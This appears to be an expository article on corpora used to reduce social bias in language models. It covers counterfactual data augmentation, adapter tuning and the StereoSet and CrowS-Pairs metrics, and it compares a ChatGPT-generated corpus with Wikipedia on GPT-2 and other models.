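# Text generated by large language models as a debiasing corpus: distribution mismatch and negative transfer

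## Social bias in language models and what a debiasing corpus does

A debiasing corpus is text on which developers further train a language model, called the target model, to weaken stereotyped associations it learned from its original training text. Researchers have mostly used external corpora, which are taken from existing human writing such as Wikipedia or news commentary. They can now also have a large language model, called the generator, write the corpus. Most direct tests of generated corpora have used small or older target models: BERT (Google, 2018), GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019), and models of one to three billion parameters. The findings may not hold for the much larger assistants that people use in 2026.

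### How a model comes to link nurses with "she"

A language model assigns probabilities to words based on the words around them, using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a program withholds a word from a real text, compares the model's probabilities with the actual word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more probable in that context. The model can learn social associations this way without anyone programming them. If 90 of 100 pronouns that refer to nurses in the training text are "she", the model that predicts this text best will give "she" a probability of about 90 per cent after "The nurse said that". It may likewise learn to associate engineers with "he". Both associations accurately summarize the text, but they do harm when a system applies them to a particular person, for example when it sorts an application from a male nurse.

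Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, measured such associations in BERT and in ALBERT, a more compact relative. In one test, they gave models trained to rate sentence similarity the pair "A man is walking" and "A nurse is walking", then the same pair with "woman" in place of "man". A model that ignored gender would rate both pairs the same. For the large version of BERT, the difference between the two ratings across professions had a correlation of 0.56 with the share of women in each profession, according to US labour statistics.

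BERT and GPT-2 differ in which words they predict from. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15 per cent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each passage at random and trained the model to recover them from the text on both sides, which makes it a masked model. GPT-2 is a next-word model, which predicts each token only from the tokens to its left. From "She is a nurse", BERT can learn to predict "nurse" from "she" and also "she" from "nurse". GPT-2 can learn only to predict "nurse" from "she", because "nurse" comes later in the sentence. The two models were also trained on different text. BERT's was English Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 3.3 billion words together, while GPT-2's was web pages that Reddit users had linked to. A debiasing corpus drawn from Wikipedia is therefore more similar to BERT's training text than to GPT-2's.

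### Further training and the swapping of group words

Further training repeats the original procedure on a much smaller text, with BERT predicting hidden words and GPT-2 predicting next words. In its plain form, the procedure does not refer to bias, so the developer can influence the model's associations only by choosing the training sentences.

The developer also has to decide which parameters may change. In full fine-tuning all of them may. In adapter tuning the developer freezes the original model, inserts small new layers and trains only those. Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, compared the two on the smallest standard versions of BERT and GPT-2. Inside such a model each token travels from layer to layer as a list of 768 numbers, h. Their adapter squeezes this list down to 16 numbers, applies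 a simple non-linear function f, expands the result back to 768 and adds it to the original list:

h becomes h + f(h × W_down) × W_up

Training changes only the two weight matrices, W_down and W_up, and a few accompanying parameters. For BERT, that came to 304,320 trainable parameters, less than 0.3 per cent of the 109.5 million frozen ones. Because the original parameters don't change, a developer can later remove the adapter. The approach is now common enough that *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package for fairness methods, includes a ready-made debiasing adapter.

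Adapter tuning reduces bias about as well as full fine-tuning. Xie and Lukasiewicz trained models on a sample of Wikipedia rebalanced for gender and measured the stereotype score (SS), the percentage of test items on which a model prefers the stereotyped sentence. The ideal score is 50. BERT's SS fell from 60.28 to 56.43 with full fine-tuning and to 56.04 with the adapter. For GPT-2, full fine-tuning lowered SS by less than one point, from 62.65 to 61.88, but made the model much worse at predicting text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, nearly tripled on a sample of Wikipedia text, from 29.7 to 81.8.

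The standard way to rebalance such a corpus is counterfactual data augmentation (CDA). It swaps group words, which name or mark a social group ("she", "king", "Scottish"), and leaves associated words alone. Associated words are the occupations and traits that a stereotype ties to a group ("nurse", "boss", "kindness"). The developer starts with a list of paired group words, such as she and he, woman and man, or wife and husband. A program finds every sentence that contains any of these words and adds a copy to the corpus with each group word replaced by its partner. *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* (2023) gives the example "She is a nurse", which becomes "He is a nurse". If the sentence also mentioned "her husband", the program would have to swap those words too. After the program has processed the whole corpus, "nurse" follows "he" exactly as often as it follows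 "she", so fitting the corpus well does not lead a model to favor either pronoun.

Webster and colleagues tried two forms of CDA. Two-sided CDA keeps the original sentences alongside the swapped ones, while one-sided CDA keeps only the swapped ones. From the hundred imaginary nurse sentences, ninety with "she" and ten with "he", two-sided CDA produces two hundred sentences, a hundred with each pronoun. One-sided CDA produces ten with "she" and ninety with "he". This reversal helps offset the imbalance a model has already learned. When Webster and colleagues trained public models further on swapped sentences alone, the associations shifted more than under two-sided CDA but sometimes overshot, linking professions to the opposite gender.

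The two-sided form, which they used to train models from scratch, was steadier. In large BERT, the correlation on the nurse-is-walking test dropped from 0.56 to 0.06 (with a wide spread between runs, 0.21), and accuracy at rating similarity stayed at 0.89. Training from scratch takes a lot of compute, but two-sided CDA does not require it. Xie and Lukasiewicz also kept the originals and only trained existing models further.

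The swap is harder for religion and race because each has more than two groups. If a program replaces each word at random, "church" and "mosque" in the same sentence may both become "synagogue", which removes the contrast between them. Two Christian words that refer to the same people may also be split, with one becoming Jewish and the other Muslim. Xie and Lukasiewicz avoid this by reassigning all the groups in a sentence at once, so that each group maps to one other group and no two groups merge.

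How far the effect spreads beyond the listed words is less clear. Webster and colleagues' list contained gendered nouns but no first names. They had large BERT fill blanks in short templates and counted the answers that depended significantly on the gender of the person mentioned. CDA cut the count from 1.0 to 0.1 per template when the templates used nouns such as "the poetess", but only from 3.4 to 3.1 when they used first names. In a follow-up, they swapped names beginning with A to M and tested on names beginning with N to Z. The count for the untouched names fell from 2.5 to 2.0 when the program chose replacement names of either gender at random, and hardly changed in the other variants. Some of the benefit therefore carries over to other words, but a debiasing corpus has the strongest effect on the words it contains.

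### Measuring the bias that remains

He, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *MABEL*, distinguish extrinsic measures of bias, which compare a system's results for different groups on a practical task, from intrinsic measures, which examine the model's word probabilities or internal representations. Extrinsic measures are closer to the harm people would experience, but they take more time and computing power, and papers on debiasing rely heavily on intrinsic measures.

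A common extrinsic measure is the gap in true positive rates between groups. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies from 28 occupations and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the text. The true positive rate for female surgeons is the share of them correctly labelled as surgeons. One simple classifier, based only on which words occurred, correctly labelled 71 per cent of the male surgeons and 54.5 per cent of the female ones, a gap of 16.5 points. Women made up 14.6 per cent of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6 per cent of those correctly labelled, so a recruiter who relied on this classifier would have made an existing imbalance worse.

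Gaps between men and women can run in opposite directions in different occupations and cancel out in an average. *What's in a Name?* (2019) therefore squares the gap for each occupation, averages the squares and takes the square root. He et al. trained BERT on the same biographies and found an overall accuracy of 84.69 per cent for men and 83.50 per cent for women. That is a gap of only 1.19 percentage points, but the root-mean-square gap across occupations was 14.4 points.

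The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) is an intrinsic measure, meaning that it uses a model's internal representations. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) put single words into bland templates such as "This is Katie" and took the vector, or list of numbers, that a model computes for each sentence. SEAT compares vectors by cosine similarity, which is high when they point in the same direction. The score for each sentence with a group word is its average similarity to one set of associated words (career, say) minus its average similarity to another (family). The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores over all the group sentences. An effect size of zero means no measured difference between the groups. May and colleagues warn that SEAT can reveal bias but cannot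 show that a model has none.

CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet use word probabilities instead, and a model "prefers" a sentence in these tests when it gives that sentence the higher score. For *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) had American crowdworkers write pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "People who live in trailer parks are alcoholics" and the same claim about people who live in mansions. The set has 1,508 pairs and covers nine kinds of bias. Its SS, again with 50 as the ideal, can be computed in two ways. Nangia and colleagues score the words that the two sentences share, given the words that differ, because a name like John may be more probable than Shaniqua simply because it is more common. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, score the differing words themselves,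 and later debiasing papers often follow them. On the gender pairs, BERT gets 58.0 by the first method and 57.25 by the second. These scores are close, but figures from different papers are not always comparable. The test was designed for masked models, but *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that it also works with next-word models.

StereoSet adds a check on whether the model still handles language. Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, offer three ways to complete a sentence. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" the options are "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (its opposite) and "fish" (nonsense). BERT receives a score for each word in the blank. For GPT-2, which cannot look ahead, the score comes from the probability of the whole completed sentence. SS is the percentage of items on which the model prefers "soft" to "determined". The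 language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage of comparisons in which it prefers a meaningful option to the meaningless one, and here the ideal is 100. A third figure, ICAT, combines them:

ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

The fraction is 1 when SS is 50 and drops to 0 when the model always picks the stereotype or always picks its opposite. A perfect model scores 100, and one that guesses at random scores 50.

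He and colleagues report an LMS of 84.17 and an SS of 60.28 for BERT on the gender items. Since 100 − 60.28 = 39.72 is smaller than 60.28, the ICAT is 84.17 × 39.72 / 50 = 66.86. They also tested FairFil, a debiasing method that passes BERT's output through a trained filter. Its SS was 50.93, almost ideal, but its LMS was 44.85, worse than random guessing, and its ICAT was 44.01. The filtered model showed almost no preference for stereotypes because it had lost most of its preference for sensible answers over meaningless ones. He and colleagues had to rebuild FairFil themselves, and they attribute the low LMS to the filter not having been trained together with the part of BERT that predicts words. Their own method showed a similar pattern when they removed word prediction from its training, with LMS falling to 55.8 and SS moving to 51.1.

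A low SS can also mean that a model was weak to begin with. Nadeem and colleagues found an SS of 50.5 but an LMS of only 68.2 in the base version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that had not been debiased. In the GPT-2 family, both scores rose with model size, LMS from 83.6 in the smallest version they tested to 88.3 in the largest, and SS from 56.4 to 60.1. This suggests that a model learns stereotypes along with everything else in its training text.

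Some newer debiasing methods also lower LMS. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports two sets of results in which BiasEdit brought SS to between 40 and 52, while LMS fell by 13.56 points in one and 26.07 in the other. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), one of the methods compared moved the gender SS of Meta's Llama-3.2 towards 50 but substantially lowered its LMS. ICAT exposes extreme cases like these but can mask milder ones. A model with a perfect SS and an LMS of 66.86 would have the same ICAT as ordinary BERT, although it would be much worse for most purposes. The three scores are best read together, though all of them are limited by the weaknesses of the test sentences.

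A debiasing corpus should thus bring the stereotype score (SS) closer to 50 and leave the language modeling score (LMS) about the same. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) can only copy and edit sentences already in a corpus, so if few of them mention nurses or engineers, swapping pronouns will not produce many more. A large language model can generate as many sentences about male nurses and female engineers as the researcher wants. But these sentences may differ from the text that the target model learned from, and further training on mismatched text can make the model worse at the task of interest, which researchers call negative transfer. The questions are therefore whether generated sentences can replace human-written ones and how much they might reduce the model's performance.

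## Human-written debiasing corpora and where they fall short

Seven of the ten general-purpose debiasing methods that He and colleagues list draw at least partly on Wikipedia. Wikipedia is free, large and mostly grammatical, but it was not written to weaken stereotypes. Researchers who use it or any other external corpus must first turn ordinary sentences into something that reduces the target model's bias.

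### From ordinary text to a correction

Xie and Lukasiewicz use the most direct method. They apply CDA to English Wikipedia, keep a random 20 per cent of the result, and train the model on it for two epochs. Other methods add a step that refers to bias explicitly, and they can use less text.

Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, collected sentences from news commentary that contain a group word or an associated word. Their method, Context-Debias, averages a group word's vectors over all its sentences to get a single vector, v. It then trains the model to make the following loss small, where e is the vector of an associated word in a sentence:

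L = 0.2 × Σ (v · e)² + 0.8 × Σ ‖w_new − w_old‖²

The product v · e is zero when the two vectors are at right angles, so the first sum pushes the vector for "nurse" towards containing no gender information. The second sum keeps the vector for every word w in the sentences with group words close to what it was before debiasing.

Sent-Debias leaves the model's parameters unchanged and corrects its sentence vectors instead. Liang, Li and colleagues (*Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, 2020) took sentences from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, the television series *Friends* and spoken video reviews. They swapped the group words to get sentences that differ only in the group, then used the model's vectors for these sentences to estimate a "bias direction", v, scaled to length one. The method replaces any new sentence vector h with h − (h · v)v, which removes the part of h that lies along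 v. In practice, it can remove several such directions.

MABEL, a method from He and colleagues, uses entailment pairs, in which the first sentence implies the second, such as "A woman is playing a violin on stage" and "A woman is playing music". They took about 134,000 sentences from two public collections of such pairs and added gender-swapped copies. One part of the training makes the model represent each sentence as similar to the one it implies and different from unrelated ones. Another penalizes the squared difference between the similarity of the original pair and that of the swapped pair, so that the model treats the inference the same way for a man and a woman. Ordinary word prediction is an optional third part.

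### Absurd swaps and unswapped names

A program that swaps words from a list ignores their context. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (Tokpo and Calders, 2023) applied a popular word list to online biographies. A woman's "Bachelor of Science" became a man's "Spinster of Science", and her "Masters of Architecture" became his "Mistresses of Architecture". The list also lacked "himself" and some first names, so the swaps produced sentences like "When she was just a kid, Mark had a strong passion for music".

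Xie and Lukasiewicz's list avoids some of these errors, since it includes "himself" and leaves out "bachelor" and "master". But it contains no first names, and it pairs "her" with both "him" and "his", so a program needs some grammar to choose between them. Their lists for race and religion are weaker, with six sets of three words each, compared with more than fifty pairs for gender. The race list includes "black" and "white", so a program can change "black coat" to "caucasian coat".

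Names have received the most attention. Tokpo and Calders describe three earlier fixes: removing sentences with names, replacing names with a neutral marker, and pairing male and female first names using US Social Security records. The first loses text, and the second produces text unlike what the model will process in use. The third works fairly well. The original biographies had a perplexity of 56.6 under a small version of GPT-2. Swapping gendered words but not names raised it to 72.8, but swapping paired names as well raised it only to 59.8. Tokpo and Calders also trained a language model to write the swapped versions, which corrected many of the remaining errors but lowered perplexity only to 59.7. The model introduced some errors too, such as changing "Bachelor of Nursing" to "Master of Nursing".

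Training on awkward sentences may still reduce bias. Tokpo and Calders used a BERT classifier to sort biographies into male-dominated and female-dominated occupations, with data selected to exaggerate the link between occupation and gender. The gap in true positive rates between men and women was 0.105 without debiasing. It fell to 0.065 with swapping alone, 0.045 with paired names and 0.043 with the model-written versions. In toxic comment detection, the list with paired names left a smaller gap than the language model, 0.021 against 0.039. In these tests, swapping the names helped noticeably, but fixing the remaining absurdities made little consistent difference.

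### Few sentences that bear on the stereotype

CDA can weaken the link between "nurse" and "she" only if the two words occur in the same passage. It would add a copy of "She arrived on Tuesday" with "he", but neither version mentions nurses. It is hard to say how scarce the useful sentences are. Kaneko and Bollegala found 53,512 sentences with a gendered group word and 34,148 with an associated word, but they do not report how many had both. The shortage is mainly a problem for CDA. Context-Debias can work without sentences that contain both, because it learns the group vector from one set of sentences and applies it to the other, and Sent-Debias needs only group words.

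Liang and colleagues tested whether more varied text improves debiasing in versions of BERT, measuring bias by SEAT effect size. With the number of sentences fixed at 1,080, the average effect size tended to fall as they went from one source to four. Using more Wikipedia sentences, up to 13,750, also helped, though for one version of BERT the improvement soon levelled off. But even bland templates such as "This is ___" achieved more than half the reduction that natural sentences did. The average effect size was 0.354 for ordinary BERT, 0.298 with templates and 0.256 with natural sentences.

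Yang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *ADEPT*, found little benefit from using more sentences. They tested their method on the large version of BERT. It makes paired group words such as "uncle" and "aunt" more alike in their distances from neutral words. With 100, 1,000 and 10,000 sentences per group, the StereoSet SS was 60.9, 61.2 and 61.6. Differences this small could easily be chance, but they give no sign that a hundredfold increase in text reduced bias. A small but varied corpus may therefore be enough for methods that only need to locate group words among a model's vectors. CDA needs more from its corpus because it has to show the model each association it is meant to weaken.

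### Unequal coverage of groups

The news commentary that Kaneko and Bollegala used for Context-Debias had 42,489 sentences with masculine words and 11,023 with feminine ones, almost four to one. Two-sided CDA would remove this imbalance by swapping gendered words, but Context-Debias does not do this. Its averaging stops the extra masculine sentences from dominating the first part of the loss, but they still dominate the second part, which preserves information already in the model.

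The imbalance probably does little harm. When Yang and colleagues used the same number of sentences for each word in a pair, such as "waiter" and "waitress", the StereoSet SS stayed at 62.3 and the CrowS-Pairs SS moved slightly away from the ideal, from 52.3 to 53.4. They still used equal counts in their final method.

A more serious problem is that human-written corpora provide far fewer sentences for some kinds of bias than for others. Yang and colleagues gathered 44,683 sentences for each gender from news commentary alone, but only 5,972 each for Judaism, Christianity and Islam, even after adding a large collection of books. Debiasing does not help groups missing from the word lists, and Xie and Lukasiewicz say their lists do not cover people with non-binary genders.

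Their results were also much worse for religion and race than for gender. After full fine-tuning on Wikipedia with religious words swapped, BERT's SS on the religious items of CrowS-Pairs rose from 62.9 to 65.3, and with an adapter it rose to 68.0. Swapping racial words lowered the CrowS-Pairs SS from 62.3 to about 57 with either kind of training, but the StereoSet SS for race rose slightly. Xie and Lukasiewicz suggest that the short, ambiguous word lists caused these poor results, though they did not test this. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 religious items, so a changed preference on one item moves the score by almost a point.

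### What further training costs

In their 2022 survey, Meade and colleagues compared five debiasing techniques on BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and found that most of them made the models worse at predicting text. Sent-Debias gave GPT-2 the largest drop in gender SS, from 62.65 to 56.05, but raised its perplexity from 30.2 to 65.5. CDA on a tenth of Wikipedia raised GPT-2's perplexity only to 35.3, but it also raised gender SS. Xie and Lukasiewicz, who trained on more of Wikipedia with different settings, found that CDA lowered gender SS slightly.

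The clumsy swapped sentences are a plausible cause of the loss of language ability. They can be compared with another technique in the survey, which trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia sentences without swaps and increased dropout, the random switching-off of parts of a model during training.

| Model | LMS before | LMS after CDA | LMS after dropout | Gender SS before | Gender SS after CDA |
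|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.17 | 83.08 | 83.04 | 60.28 | 59.61 |
| ALBERT | 89.77 | 77.11 | 77.05 | 59.93 | 55.85 |
| RoBERTa | 88.93 | 88.83 | 88.81 | 66.32 | 64.43 |
| GPT-2 | 91.01 | 90.36 | 90.40 | 62.65 | 64.02 |

The two techniques lowered LMS by almost the same amount for all four models. ALBERT lost over 12 points with or without swapped words. Extra dropout might lower LMS too, but the simplest explanation is that most of the loss came from further training on Wikipedia and very little from the swaps.

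Kaneko and Bollegala similarly found that Context-Debias barely affected BERT's average score on five language-understanding tasks but lowered RoBERTa's from 80.6 to 68.7. When they picked the group words and associated words at random from their lists, RoBERTa's score fell further, to 66.5. The damage can also extend well beyond the bias being targeted. Yang and colleagues applied Context-Debias to the large version of BERT, using only gender words, and tested it on a filtered version of StereoSet. LMS fell by two points on the gender items, but from 84.2 to 58.0 across all kinds of bias together.

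If further training is the main cause, the choice of text should matter. Xie and Lukasiewicz tested this on GPT-2 by replacing Wikipedia with OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's original training text. They swapped gender words in both and used passages of the same length. After full fine-tuning, perplexity was 56.5 with Wikipedia and 38.3 with OpenWebText, compared with 29.7 before debiasing. This was a single run, but it suggests that distribution mismatch is a problem for human-written corpora too. Passage length also mattered. Adapter tuning on single Wikipedia sentences lowered the CrowS-Pairs SS to 51.2, while tuning on long Wikipedia passages raised it to 59.9. Xie and Lukasiewicz suspect that a swapped word has less influence when it is one of a thousand in a passage.

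Poorer word prediction did not always mean poorer results in use. Meade and colleagues trained the debiased models on a set of standard language-understanding tasks, where BERT averaged 77.5 with CDA and 77.7 without it, and GPT-2 averaged 74.2 with CDA and 73.0 without it. They suspect that training on the tasks restores the abilities the tasks require. The trade-off between reducing bias and preserving language ability has persisted since 2022. BiasEdit showed it in 2025, and tests of plain CDA in 2026 again found a loss.

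### Debiasing without a corpus

The most reliable technique in the survey, Self-Debias, uses no corpus. It prompts the model to continue a text described as discriminatory, identifies which words become more likely, and makes those words less likely in normal use. It lowered SS for BERT and GPT-2 on every kind of bias the survey covered. But because it changes only the model's output, the benefit does not carry over when a developer trains the model for another task.

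In *Auto-Debias*, Guo, Yang and Abbasi (2022) set out to change the model without an external corpus. They argue that results depend too heavily on the choice of corpus, and that some corpora even add new biases because they do not cover the ones the model has. Auto-Debias instead searches for short prompts that bring out the bias in a masked language model such as BERT.

The search begins with the 5,000 most common words in Wikipedia. The program places each candidate between a group word and a blank, as in "he [candidate] ___" and "she [candidate] ___", and records the probabilities the model assigns to a list of associated words, such as "manager" and "receptionist", in the blank. It measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when they are identical. It keeps the candidates with the largest divergence, adds every possible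 next word to each, and repeats the process until the prompts reach a set length. Guo and colleagues then train the model to minimize the divergence on these prompts.

This worked well on the usual tests. BERT's average SEAT effect size for gender fell from 0.35 to 0.14, and RoBERTa's from 0.67 to 0.20. On the gender items of CrowS-Pairs, BERT's SS fell from 57.6 to 54.9 and RoBERTa's from 55.0 to 49.8. ALBERT's fell from 56.9 to 47.9, leaving it with a slight preference for the anti-stereotyped sentences. Guo and colleagues also report that the models kept their language-understanding abilities.

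However, the prompts are strings of words, and the search does not require them to be grammatical or meaningful. They contain no situation in which a man works as a nurse or a woman runs a company. They also do not train the model to predict ordinary text, since the loss is computed only over the listed associated words in the blank. The method still depends on hand-made lists of group words and associated words.

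## Sentences written to counter stereotypes, compared with Wikipedia

*ChatGPT Based Data Augmentation for Improved Parameter-Efficient Debiasing of LLMs* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2024) compares a debiasing corpus written by ChatGPT with the Wikipedia corpus of Xie and Lukasiewicz. It appears to be the first direct comparison of a generated debiasing corpus with a human-written one. The target models were BERT and four next-word models, the largest with three billion parameters.

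### How ChatGPT wrote the sentences

Their main method, targeted prompting, deals with one kind of bias at a time. The researchers give ChatGPT a few sample group words, such as words for race, and ask for more. They then ask for sentences that connect these words with traits or activities that go against the stereotype. ChatGPT returns each sentence with its group word and associated word, so that a program can find both. One sentence for gender, "Love the Godfather not for his power, but for his genuine kindness", pairs the group word "Godfather" with "kindness". One for race, "The Scottish community has been a beacon of innovation in various fields", pairs "Scottish" with "innovation". The researchers also ask for a variety of words and for sentences of different complexity.

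Targeted prompting works only if the developer already knows which bias to correct. For other cases, Han and colleagues tried general prompting, in which they asked ChatGPT for sentences that counter stereotypes without naming a category or providing a list of group words. ChatGPT chose the groups itself, mostly occupations and subcultures. In the first set, librarians came up five times, and nuns, rappers and bikers four times each. A typical sentence is "The football player wrote an award-winning poetry book."

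Some generated sentences do not follow the prompt. "Confucianism places great importance on family ties and respecting elders" is a conventional description of Confucianism and counters no stereotype. "In literature, Chinese philosophers have always explored the enigmatic nature of existence" links Chinese people to "enigmatic", a word long used in Western stereotypes of them. Han and colleagues print both as examples of targeted text. A general sentence, "In many communities, it's the men who are the primary gossipers", replaces a stereotype about women with an unflattering claim about men.

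ChatGPT's lists of group words were long but uneven. For race, it named well over a hundred peoples, far more than Xie and Lukasiewicz's list covered, but the first racial set has six sentences about Icelanders and three with the word "black". In the second religious set, Wicca comes up eight times and Islam five, and "Muslim" and "Jewish" are not among the group words. The gender sets differ a good deal. "Woman" is the group word in 36 sentences of the first set, three of the second and one of the third. In the third set, "baron" is the group word in ten sentences.

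Han and colleagues checked the sentences for offensive content with two automatic tools. ToxicBERT rates toxicity from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.029 for the gender sentences and about 0.01 for the others. VADER, which measures sentiment, detected almost no negative wording (an average of 0.032 for gender and less than 0.01 elsewhere). Of about 6,000 sentences, 55 scored above 0.5 on at least one measure. The researchers read these and concluded that the scores were too high because of words such as "arrogant" and "Serbian", or odd combinations like a garbage collector who specializes in aerodynamics. So the corpus contains few insults, if any. This is little evidence about stereotypes, because a stereotype can be polite, as in the sentence about Chinese philosophers.

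### Training on the associated word

The researchers trained an adapter for each target model on the sentences. For the next-word models, they first rearranged each sentence to put the associated word last. "Many students find the Quran to be enlightening" already has this order, but in the sentence about the Scottish community, "innovation" would have to move to the end. A next-word model then always has "Scottish" available when it predicts "innovation". For BERT, they kept the original order and hid the associated word.

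The researchers tried corpora of 200, 500 and 1,000 sentences. With 200, bias hardly changed, and with 1,000 the models became much worse at language, so they chose 500. They generated three sets of 500 for each of race, religion and gender, and three general sets. They trained on each set separately and averaged the results.

The Wikipedia corpus was far larger, and training GPT-2 on it took about five hours. Han and colleagues estimate that their training was about 60 times faster, which would mean around five minutes. They took the averages and spreads of the Wikipedia scores from Xie and Lukasiewicz's published results, so they compared new training runs with older ones.

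### Results on GPT-2

The table shows scores for GPT-2 before debiasing and after adapter tuning on each corpus. The ideal SS is 50 and the ideal LMS is 100. LMS is the same in all three "general" rows because the same three models were tested for each kind of bias.

| Bias and measure | Before | Wikipedia | Targeted text | General text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, StereoSet SS | 58.90 | 57.77 | 47.35 | 53.41 |
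| Race, CrowS-Pairs SS | 59.69 | 61.28 | 55.04 | 58.79 |
| Race, LMS | 91.01 | 89.01 | 89.93 | 88.74 |
| Religion, StereoSet SS | 63.26 | 62.05 | 59.72 | 62.44 |
| Religion, CrowS-Pairs SS | 62.86 | 62.10 | 57.78 | 58.73 |
| Religion, LMS | 91.01 | 90.31 | 89.35 | 88.74 |
| Gender, StereoSet SS | 62.65 | 60.33 | 59.28 | 59.77 |
| Gender, CrowS-Pairs SS | 56.87 | 52.29 | 53.31 | 52.42 |
| Gender, LMS | 91.01 | 90.87 | 90.82 | 88.74 |

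On race, targeted text did far better than Wikipedia. It moved the StereoSet SS by more than eleven points, slightly past the ideal, while Wikipedia moved it by about one. On CrowS-Pairs, targeted text improved the score and Wikipedia made it worse. Targeted text also reduced LMS less than Wikipedia did. ICAT, which combines SS and LMS, was 74.8 for the original model, 75.2 after Wikipedia and 85.2 after targeted text. The CrowS-Pairs result is less certain than the StereoSet one because scores varied more across the three targeted sets (a standard deviation of 3.63, against 0.91 on StereoSet).

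On gender, the targeted text and Wikipedia performed almost equally. The targeted text scored about one point better on StereoSet and one point worse on CrowS-Pairs, with practically the same LMS. It did better on race, where the word lists used to prepare the Wikipedia corpus were much weaker than they were for gender. Its advantage on race may therefore be due to poor word swaps in the Wikipedia text, much more than to who wrote the sentences.

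Generated text was not the best option on every test either. In Xie and Lukasiewicz's experiments, Self-Debias, which needs no corpus, brought the racial stereotype score (SS) on CrowS-Pairs to 53.29, closer to 50 than targeted text did. On StereoSet, it brought the score only to 57.33.

Han and colleagues report that targeted text reduced racial bias in GPT-2 by 19.61 per cent on StereoSet, but this is the change in the raw score, from 58.90 to 47.35. Bias is the score's distance from 50, which fell from 8.90 points to 2.65, a reduction of 70 per cent. Measured the same way, the reduction with Wikipedia text is 12.7 per cent rather than 1.9 per cent.

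The raw percentage thus makes both corpora look less effective than they were. It can also overstate an improvement, because it continues to rise after the score passes 50. A fall from 58.90 to 41.10 would count as a 30 per cent reduction, although the model would be as far from neutral as before. Han and colleagues' averages for whole models, such as 8.2 per cent for LLaMA-3B, have the same problem.

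### Results on other next-word models

Han and colleagues also tested the generated sentences on LLaMA-3B, which has three billion parameters, and on the much smaller OPT-350m and GPT-Neo-125m. They had no Wikipedia results for these models, so they could only compare each model with its original version. These tests therefore can't show whether Wikipedia would have worked as well.

Targeted text lowered every stereotype score (SS) for LLaMA-3B without lowering its language modeling score (LMS). On race, SS fell from 65.11 to 60.76 on StereoSet and from 64.92 to 61.43 on CrowS-Pairs, while LMS rose slightly, from 97.22 to 97.65. Gender improved more, with SS on StereoSet falling from 68.62 to 60.88. LLaMA-3B was still more biased on race after debiasing than GPT-2 had been before it.

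Targeted text performed worst on religion. For OPT-350m, it raised the CrowS-Pairs SS from 59.05 to 62.22, further from the ideal, although it lowered the StereoSet SS slightly, from 64.62 to 63.80. CrowS-Pairs has so few religious items that the rise reflects a changed preference on about three of them and could easily be chance. Even so, across the three models and both tests, targeted religious text lowered the raw scores by an average of only 0.7 per cent, compared with 7.2 per cent for general text. LLaMA-3B's CrowS-Pairs score fell from 75.24 to 73.02 with targeted text and to 63.81 with general text.

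Surprisingly, sentences about religion reduce religious bias less than sentences about bikers and librarians do. The group words may partly explain this, because most of them name faiths, scriptures and places of worship, while many common stereotypes are about believers. A sentence that calls the Quran enlightening does not obviously weaken an association between Muslims and violence. Han and colleagues suggest that targeted prompting suits well-defined biases and general prompting suits subtler ones, but they did not test this.

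### What else differed between the corpora

The ChatGPT and Wikipedia corpora differed in much more than who wrote them, so the GPT-2 results can't support the conclusion that ChatGPT writes better debiasing text than Wikipedia's editors do.

The most obvious difference between the two corpora is size, and it is hard to say which one this favored. Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover*, found that fine-tuning a model on just ten debiased examples significantly reduced its tendency to favor one gender, although a corpus of 500 sentences would normally be expected to be at a disadvantage. More text can also do more damage to the model, as Han and colleagues saw when they increased their corpus from 500 sentences to 1,000. A small, well-chosen set of human-written sentences might therefore have done better than a fifth of Wikipedia, but nobody ran the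 same test on 500 Wikipedia sentences.

The two corpora also differed in balance. After two-sided CDA, the Wikipedia text contained the stereotype and its opposite in equal measure, while ChatGPT's sentences were supposed to contain only the opposite. They therefore resemble one-sided CDA, which tends to overshoot, and the SS of 47.35 on race looks like a mild case of this. People can write one-sided text too, so any advantage from one-sidedness does not depend on a language model.

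The training formats also differed. The Wikipedia examples averaged about 107 tokens, and GPT-2 learned to predict all of them, most of which had nothing to do with any group. The ChatGPT sentences that Han and colleagues print have between five and sixteen words, with the associated word moved to the end for GPT-2. Format alone can change the scores a lot. On CrowS-Pairs, Xie and Lukasiewicz found an 8.8-point gap between single Wikipedia sentences and long passages. That is larger than the 6.2-point gap on race between Wikipedia and targeted text.

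The two teams also used different criteria to choose the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Xie and Lukasiewicz chose theirs by how well the model predicted held-out text from the debiasing corpus. Han and colleagues chose theirs partly by the ratio of SS to LMS, the measures they then used to compare the corpora. This gave the generated text an advantage over Wikipedia. For GPT-2 on race, the learning rate was 1,000 times higher for the Wikipedia adapter (0.005) than for the ChatGPT adapter (0.000005).

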